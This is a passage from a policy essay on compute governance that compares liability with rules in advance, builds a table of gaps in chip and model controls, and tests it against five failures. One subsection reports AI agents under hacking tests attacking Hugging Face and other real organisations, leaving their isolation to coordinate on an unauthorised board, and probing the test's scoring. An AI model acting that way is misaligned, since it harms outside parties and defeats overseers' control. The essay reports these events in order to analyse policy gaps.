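If A has $40 billion of assets and is certain to be sued, testing reduces its expected damages by 0.002 × $40 billion = $80 million, which is more than the tests cost. If A has $10 billion of assets, testing reduces them by only $20 million.

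Shavell concluded that using both systems together is often best. Liability leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the rule requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard. But if liability is too weak to do this, as in the last two rows, adding it to the rule achieves nothing.

### Shavell's conditions and large training runs

A developer knows its training data and test results, and officials mostly don't, which is a reason to favour liability. That reason is weaker before training starts, when the developer doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do either. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suspect that some failures of advanced AI may be impossible to predict.

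Officials may also know things that developers don't. Shavell extended his model to this case by splitting the harm into one part that only the company knows and another that only the regulator knows. For AI, the developer might know how much its model would help someone design a pathogen, while an intelligence agency might know how many groups are trying to make one. Article 52 lets a developer share some of what it knows by arguing in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, although the Commission may reject the argument.

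Ability to pay gives a stronger case for rules in advance, because a disaster could cost more than a developer owns. Shavell observed that this can be true even of large firms. The threat of lawsuits might still deter a few rich AI developers. In the example, developer A would run the tests without a rule if it had more than $25 billion of assets and was certain to be sued. The threat would do little to deter a start-up with a powerful model. A fine could still deter the start-up, because a regulator that checked every developer would need a fine only slightly above the $50 million cost of the tests.

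Lawsuits are also less likely when victims can't trace the harm or when each of them loses only a little. Both problems would arise if criminals used a published model, running on their own computers, for thousands of small frauds. A company that runs its own model for customers is easier to sue because it keeps records of accounts and requests. Courts could compensate for missing lawsuits by doubling the damages when only half of injurers are sued, but the developer's assets limit that remedy too.

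The best argument for waiting until after the event is the lower cost of administration. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, used the example of restaurants that should install sprinklers. A system costs $2,000 and lowers the long-term risk of a fire that does $100,000 of damage from 4 to 1 per cent. If an inspection costs $500, a regulator that checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court examines only the 1 per cent that burn, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant. Random inspections narrow the difference but don't remove it, because sprinklers reduce the number of fires but not the number of inspections.

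For the largest training runs, the saving matters less. Only tens of organisations build the most advanced models, and a rule for developer A would be worth having as long as checking it cost less than $150 million. But expense may not be the main drawback of checking. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could expose commercial secrets, threaten personal privacy and concentrate power. A registry of every chip would also burden many owners who will never train a large model.

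Economists disagree about whether obeying a rule should protect a company from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, and that the resulting uncertainty can discourage useful activity. They think compliance with a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Shavell (2012) argued that compliance should give no such protection, because regulators can't practically examine as many aspects of a company's conduct as a court can. A compute threshold is an extreme case of this limitation, since it measures only one thing.

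I think Shavell's conditions favour rules in advance for the largest runs, mainly because of harm that nobody could pay for or trace. "In advance" here means before the harm, so a law requiring tests before the release on 1 March would meet the conditions just as well as a refusal to sell the chips on 10 January would.

### How early to act

Sastry and colleagues recommend using compute-based controls only for risks that justify control before any harm occurs. Shavell's conditions offer one way to apply this advice. Fake restaurant reviews written with a model do modest harm, and a fine afterwards may be enough, so this risk does not justify withholding chips. The same reasoning does not apply to help with a biological weapon, because no payment afterwards would make up for the harm.

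When a risk justifies early control, officials still have to decide how early to act. On 10 January they know who the buyer is and little else. They could learn the customer and the planned computation in July, the computation actually used in September, and the results of safety tests by March. But they can no longer refuse the sale after January, and if the developer publishes the model's weights in March, nobody can recall the copies.

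Allocation measures such as export controls act near the start of this sequence, before most of the reliable information they need exists. They work best when the main concern is who the buyer is, such as a hostile army. They are less suited to risks that depend on what a particular model turns out to do.

### Proactive and reactive enforcement

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose controls at every stage. Governments would write the rules first and enforce them while companies sold and used the chips, and auditors would check supply-chain records and logs of computation afterwards.

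Enforcement in this plan can be proactive or reactive. Customer checks and licensed chips are proactive because they block a forbidden training run before it happens. Seizing smuggled chips or fining a data centre is reactive because it follows a violation.

Reactive enforcement doesn't fit the stated order, because officials can't fine a data centre until they have found the violation. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a cycle in which verification uncovers violations that proactive enforcement missed. Auditors' findings can also change the rules. For instance, when a new model matched earlier ones with less computation, an expert panel could use that evidence to revise the compute threshold for the next training run.

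Whether enforcement is reactive or proactive also depends on the event in question. Suppose the location check in February shows that some of the 20,000 chips are not in the country named on the export licence, and officials seize them in March. The seizure is reactive enforcement against smuggling and proactive enforcement against any training run that the smugglers had planned.

### What a timetable can reveal

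Listing a measure's steps by date makes it easy to see a duty that no later check supports. An American laboratory must test H200 chips before they go to China, but that test can't show where the chips are a year later. The EU notice has a similar problem because it rests on the developer's own figures. The American chip grants do better because a company must reach the next milestone before it receives the next payment.

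The other weakness is that a sanction can depend on detection that nobody has arranged. Under Article 52, the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk if it becomes aware of one that the developer never reported. It may also act on an alert from a panel of scientists. But the article doesn't require the compute provider to report anything, even if it knows that a customer rented 20,000 chips for 90 days.

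Listing the steps in order is enough to find these weaknesses, without labelling them ex ante or ex post. The labels are harder to use consistently. An official thinking of the sale would class licence expiry as ex post, while a colleague thinking of the release would class it as ex ante. Agreeing on the event first would resolve the disagreement, except over measures such as location checks, which continue before and after the event.

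## Which classification shows the gaps

Compute policy can have three kinds of gaps, and a classification that exposes one kind may hide another. An empty category is a possible measure that nobody has adopted, like a fire extinguisher missing from a house. A missing precondition is something an adopted measure needs in order to work, like the battery missing from a smoke alarm. An uncovered failure is something that has already gone wrong and that no measure addresses, like a pipe that burst last winter. A list of fire-safety equipment would reveal the missing extinguisher, and perhaps the missing battery, but not the burst pipe.

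American export controls on AI chips depend on several preconditions that are missing. According to Ansari, officials must be able to check who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale. They must notice when someone sends chips on through a third country. They must also stop barred users from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Yet a classification by function would put export controls under "allocation", so someone looking only for empty categories would miss these gaps.

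### Crossing two classifications

A short list of categories rarely has an empty one, because each category is broad. Combining two lists in a grid gives narrower categories, and some of them are likely to be empty.

In the 1960s the American doctor William Haddon devised a matrix that shows gaps in efforts to prevent road injuries. It divides time into before, during and after the crash, and the causes of injury into the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. *A life course approach to injury prevention* places good brakes under the vehicle before the crash, and speed limits under the surroundings before the crash. Wearing a seat belt belongs to the person during the crash. A carmaker that has considered only brakes can see from the matrix that there are eight other combinations to consider. Public health planners have since used the matrix for other dangers, including pandemic influenza.

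Vriend, Gouttebarge and colleagues (2017), in *Intervention Strategies Used in Sport Injury Prevention Studies*, used a version with 20 cells to sort 155 studies. Just over half dealt with what athletes do before an injury, mostly training. Only 14 dealt with the rules of a sport, and none tested a rule change meant to prevent a second injury, such as free substitution while a doctor examines a player off the field. Studies of rule changes reported significant effects more often than studies of training, although few were controlled trials.

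Vriend and colleagues then asked whether the cells with few studies were real gaps. Rugby researchers concentrate on rules and protective equipment, while football researchers concentrate on training. Rugby players collide much more often, so the difference may be sensible.

Ritchey's work on morphological analysis, a method for listing every combination of several variables and then removing those that make no sense, offers a way to answer that question cell by cell. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives three reasons for ruling out a combination:

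- **Formal:** the two parts contradict each other. A Swedish plan for bomb shelters could not both build only in the largest cities and give everyone the same quality of shelter.
- **Empirical:** the world doesn't allow it, at least with present technology. Engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes but cannot prevent earthquakes.
- **Normative:** people could do it but think they shouldn't. Swedish fire chiefs saw that a rescue service could own specialised equipment without training its staff to use it, and considered that bad policy.

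In a classification of compute policies, a cell is impossible if a formal or empirical reason rules it out, and undesirable if a normative reason does. Otherwise it is simply unfilled. Ritchey warns against presenting a moral or political preference as a fact, and advises recording the reason for each judgement immediately, because people soon forget their reasons.

Crossing all five classifications would give 480 combinations (3 functions × 8 stages × 5 aims × 2 sides of the market × 2 positions in time). Ritchey's method makes such a number manageable by comparing the variables two at a time, since one incompatible pair of values rules out every combination that contains it. Here that would take 147 comparisons. But even if each of the twelve test measures occupied five combinations, they would fill at most 60 of the 480, and most of the others would be empty because the list is short.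 *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) treats an ordinary two-way table as a small model of the same kind, and two variables are enough for twelve measures.

### Three functions at eight stages

The next table sets the triad against eight stages in the lives of chips and models. It omits model design and counts enhancement as part of the training run. Each measure appears wherever it imposes a duty or requires a device, so measures with several duties appear more than once. Ordinary fines and prosecutions don't count as enforcement here, because nearly every law has them and they would fill the column.

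This table does not come from a published source. Its placements and the reasons for its empty cells are judgements made for this comparison, and no second person has classified the same measures as a check.

| Stage | Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | *Empty* | *Empty* | Licensed chips (proposed) |
| Fabrication | Chip registry (proposed) | Controls on chipmaking equipment; subsidies for chip plants | *Empty* |
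| Sale | Exporters' records of identity checks; chip registry (proposed) | Export controls on chips; limits on remote access; compute reserve (proposed) | Location verification (proposed) |
| Data centre | Cluster reporting (revoked); location verification (proposed) | Licensed chips, if the authority rations licences (proposed) | Licensed chips (proposed) |
| Cloud rental | General duty to check customers' identity (proposed) | Public compute for researchers; limits on remote access; compute reserve (proposed) | *Empty* |
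| Training run | EU notice | *Empty* | *Empty* |
| Inference | EU incident reports | *Empty* | EU power to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Resale or retirement | Chip registry (proposed) | Re-export licences | *Empty* |

The Texas pause on grid connections has a stage, the data centre, but no function, so it is not in the table. Ritchey would add a value such as "none of the above" to the list of functions. The pause would then fit in the table, but in a category that doesn't describe what its members do.

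Sixteen of the 24 cells have an entry, but only eight contain a duty or programme that a government has adopted and kept. Counting proposals as measures would make compute policy look twice as complete as it is. No entry is in force at the data centre, the only stage at which outsiders can easily see a large cluster.

| Empty cell | Sorted as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, visibility | Unfilled | The few designers could show officials their planned chips before production |
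| Chip design, allocation | Unfilled | A limit on networking, built into some chips, would change who can assemble a large cluster |
| Fabrication, enforcement | Unfilled, but premature | It needs a rule on what plants must register or may produce, and no such rule exists |
| Cloud rental, enforcement | Unfilled | Providers already suspend customers for their own reasons, and a law could require it |
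| Training run, allocation | Impossible | A run starts only after someone has the chips |
| Training run, enforcement | Unfilled | A law could forbid large runs without approval, although hardware to enforce it has no prototype |
| Inference, allocation | Unfilled | Governments could pay for inference for defensive uses |
| Resale or retirement, enforcement | Undesirable as a general duty | It would burden every later owner of a chip |

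Allocation during a training run is impossible because all the compute in a run goes to one model. Any choice between projects happens earlier, when someone obtains the chips. A rule requiring developers to devote part of their compute to safety research would be allocation, but it would apply to companies, which have no row in the table.

Enforcement at the chip plant would mean catching factories that make chips without registering them. Sastry and colleagues mention doing this by putting instruments on the manufacturing equipment and by searching for undeclared purchases of materials. A policy in this cell would have nothing to enforce until the registry exists.

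Calling enforcement at resale undesirable is a normative judgement. It is based on Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone, which applies here because many second-hand buyers will have only a few chips. Someone who worried more about smuggling than about those buyers would call the cell unfilled instead.

The sorting rule also affects which cells are empty. People who use Haddon's matrix usually put a smoke detector in the "during" row because it works during the fire, even though someone installed it years earlier. If this table also sorted policies by when they work, licensed chips would move to the training run and location verification to resale, filling two cells that are now empty. The table sorts by point of attachment instead, so an empty cell shows who has no duty at that stage, and something may still go wrong there.

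A broad category can also hide a gap. Ritchey advises splitting a category when it combines cases that must be kept separate elsewhere in the model, and merging two categories that are always treated the same. Enhancement of existing models probably deserves its own row, because the EU notice that fills the cell for training runs would not reveal an outsider who fine-tuned a published model with a thousand chips.

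### Five failures known by 2026

An empty cell may mark a problem, so another test of a classification is whether it would have revealed problems that did occur. In the table below, "yes" means that someone who sorted the measures in force shortly before the failure would have found an empty place or an unanswered question that led to it. "Timetable" means listing a measure's steps by date. The ratings, like the placements above, are judgements made for this comparison. Classification by aim has no column because its rating would be "no" for all five failures.

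| Failure | Triad | Target | Stage | Supply and demand | Timetable | Function by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted after sale | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barred users renting compute abroad | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Capability added after training | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting duty lost with an order | No | No | No | No | No | No |
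| AI agents acting on real systems during tests | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |

#### Chips diverted after sale

Most of the evidence that smugglers move restricted chips to China comes from criminal charges that courts have yet to decide. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice-president of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The indictment describes $2.5 billion in orders through a company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, with servers worth at least $510 million going on to China. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct breached its policies.

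Another defendant, the owner of a Californian company, allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that prosecutors had also announced a smuggling case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

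At the round price of $30,000 a chip used earlier, $510 million would buy 17,000 chips. Some of the money would go to other expensive server parts, but even half as many chips would be about eleven times the roughly 750 at which the American rule on remote access applies.

The crossed table shows this gap in its row for resale, where a government may refuse permission but has no measure in force for finding out whether anyone has resold a chip. Classification by stage would not have shown it, because export controls cover resale as well as the first sale, so the resale stage looks covered. The triad reveals the gap if officials ask whether export controls provide visibility, and a timetable reveals it because there is no entry after the licence.

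Filling the gap may not be enough, however. The Super Micro defendants allegedly deceived the equipment's auditors. Under the Chip Security Act, officials could rely on audits alone, so they could put a measure in the empty cell and still lose track of the chips.

#### Barred users renting compute abroad

By early 2024, it was already known that companies barred from importing chips might rent them abroad. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, and Sastry and colleagues wrote in a footnote that February that cloud customers "can and do" rent capacity across borders. The American limit on remote access took effect two years and nine months after the footnote.

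The triad would not have revealed the lack of restrictions on cloud rental, because allocation was its fullest category. The crossed table would have helped only a little, because public compute for researchers, which doesn't restrict anyone, already filled the entry for cloud rental under allocation. The table for supply and demand separates restriction from support, a distinction the crossed table lacks. If the allocation column had been split into giving and withholding compute, the withholding half would have been empty at cloud rental until November 2026.

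Classification by target comes closest to showing the gaps. Export controls applied to chips and destinations, and bound exporters. Listing the possible targets would have shown that no restriction bound compute providers or depended on who their customers were.

#### Capability added after training

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performs better with more compute per answer. None of the test measures in force at the time placed a duty on inference, so classifying them by stage would have shown that the inference stage was empty.

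The crossed table now has two entries for inference, both from the EU's law, but the gap remains. Training compute triggers both the duty to report incidents and the heavier obligations, so they may not cover a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP in training and becomes capable at inference. Someone sorting the measures in December 2026 would miss a gap that was easy to see two years earlier. Sorting by what triggers a duty, instead of the stage at which it applies, would show the gap again.

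Even defenders of thresholds recognise the problem. *Beyond Training* calls Erben and colleagues' framework the most detailed technical defence of the EU threshold, but notes that it covers only training and leaves inference as an open question. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a practical tool, but want governments to add capability tests and monitoring after release.

#### A reporting duty lost with an order

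The American duty to report large clusters and training runs ended when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. No scheme in the table would have drawn attention to the risk of revocation. The schemes cover what cluster reporting provided (visibility), where it applied (the data centre), and whom it bound and when (the owner, before any harm), but not whether a president could revoke it.

The relevant question is what a measure rests on and who can end it. The regulatory category in the Compute Pause Button plan and Hood's category of authority both concern legal power, but neither distinguishes a law from an order that one person signed. A classification by legal footing would have separated them:

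- **Legislation:** American chip subsidies and the EU threshold.
- **Rules that an agency makes under a general law:** the American performance limits on exported chips, and the limits on remote access.
- **Decisions by a president, governor or agency head:** cluster reporting, the Texas pause and the NAIRR pilot.
- **Company policy:** Nvidia's requirement that some customers run its location software.

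Legislatures repeal laws too, but they need more people to agree. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, belonged to the second group. The same list suggests which policies might be reversed next. The next governor of Texas, for instance, can change the pause on her own authority.

#### AI agents acting on real systems

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it, between 11 and 13 July (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking ability.

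METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be working out how the test's scoring program worked.

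Anthropic had a case similar to OpenAI's. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

The failure falls outside the stages of all the schemes. A test involves inference, since the developer is running a trained model, but people who propose rules for inference usually have paying customers in mind. It is also unclear whether the incident-reporting duty in the EU's law would apply, because a hacking test might count as either research or internal use. The law exempts research on a model before it reaches the market, but *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo for the view that the law covers systems that companies use internally, with only narrow exceptions.

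The list of opponents in *Beyond Training* also leaves out models that cause damage without anyone instructing them to. The securer role for compute providers covers protecting models from outsiders, so it doesn't address Hugging Face's need for protection from the models.

Classification by target shows the gaps a little better if it includes companies as well as chips and models, because it then raises the question of what a company must do about a model it has not yet released. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from such models. The duty depends on the company's revenue and the size of its training runs, not on the compute that a test uses. Running 1,200 agents presumably takes far fewer chips than training the model behind them, so a report on the size of OpenAI's clusters would have shown nothing unusual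 in July.

### Hindsight and false alarms

It is easy to design categories that fit events that have already happened. The eight stages include cloud rental as a separate row partly because we now know that renting mattered. Still, a reader could have built the table in February 2024, because Sastry and colleagues' paper already contained the three functions, the life cycles of chips and models, and most of the proposed measures. They also named diversion and evasion among the risks of compute governance, but they mentioned cross-border renting only in a footnote, so having the categories didn't lead them to treat it as an important gap.

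The test has another bias, which is harder to correct. It counts the failures a scheme would have caught but not its false alarms, which are empty cells where nothing ever went wrong. A table with hundreds of empty cells would "predict" almost any failure. The test also relies on failures that prosecutors, companies or victims have made public, so a smuggling method that nobody has detected would not count for or against any scheme.

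Predictions made in advance would be a fairer test. Someone could record the six unfilled cells now, describe what might go wrong at each, and check at the end of 2028 how many were followed by a failure. At least two people should do the sorting. Vriend and colleagues' experience suggests that practice helps. When two reviewers chose which sports studies were relevant, they disagreed about 16 of the first 106 but only one of the next 109. Deciding whether an export control counts as enforcement is probably harder than judging whether a study is relevant.

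### Reasons to leave a cell empty

Even a correct prediction would not show that a government should act. Injury researchers separate the search for options from the choice between them. *Using the Haddon matrix* (Runyan, 1998) adds a third dimension to the matrix for making that choice, where users judge each option by criteria such as effectiveness, cost, freedom and fairness. Likewise, *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* recommends a separate decision analysis for each cell.

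Two of the unfilled cells look the same in the table, but the policies that would fill them carry different risks. Paying for defensive inference would cost public money and restrict nobody, though officials would have to decide which uses are defensive. A law requiring compute providers to cut off customers would cost the government less, but a mistake could shut down a hospital's or a newspaper's systems before a court had heard the case.

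The bias towards action can also come from the people who make the categories. Al Ramiah and colleagues wanted a way to stop certain training runs, so everything in their scheme helps to stop them. Sastry and colleagues chose functions that describe what a government can do, so any empty cell looks like a missing ability. Neither scheme has a place for a decision to do nothing or to withdraw a measure that is no longer useful, though removing a rule can be a deliberate policy, as when the US loosened its controls on the H200.

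Sastry and colleagues address the problem, though not in their classification. They discuss the risks of compute governance, and their guardrails include periodic reviews of which technologies remain under control. A table could include this reasoning by listing "no measure" as an option at every stage, with its benefits and drawbacks. Doing nothing has drawbacks too, since the five failures happened where governments had done little. But an official would then have to argue for filling a cell instead of assuming that a blank is a mistake.

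### Risks that need little compute

Every scheme compared here starts from computing power, so none can show a danger that needs very little of it, even with more rows and columns. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that small, specialised models could have dangerous abilities, including military ones, and that governments would need other tools to deal with them.

Sara Hooker's criticism of thresholds (2024) goes further. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute does not always bring more risk. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then be more dangerous than one trained with 10^26 because of how people use it, and a threshold between the two would apply to the wrong one. *Beyond Training* concludes more mildly that thresholds are a useful first filter but not a complete system of regulation.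 If thresholds are a filter, the gap is whatever should come after them, but if Hooker is right, even a filled cell for training runs gives false reassurance.

In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, treats what people call AI as a use of ordinary computing rather than a separate technology that governments can regulate by itself. Computing depends on devices, networks, data and software, so on this view a complete table would have to cover most of the digital economy, and the gaps in a table about AI chips would result from the table's scope.

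Sastry and colleagues could reply that they deliberately draw the boundary around a small class of expensive chips, which are much easier to count than computers in general. That is true for the largest training runs but less true of the measures governments have adopted. The American rule on remote access has to exempt commercial recommender systems because they run on the same chips as the models it is meant to restrict. The Texas pause does not try to separate AI from ordinary cloud storage or cryptocurrency mining.
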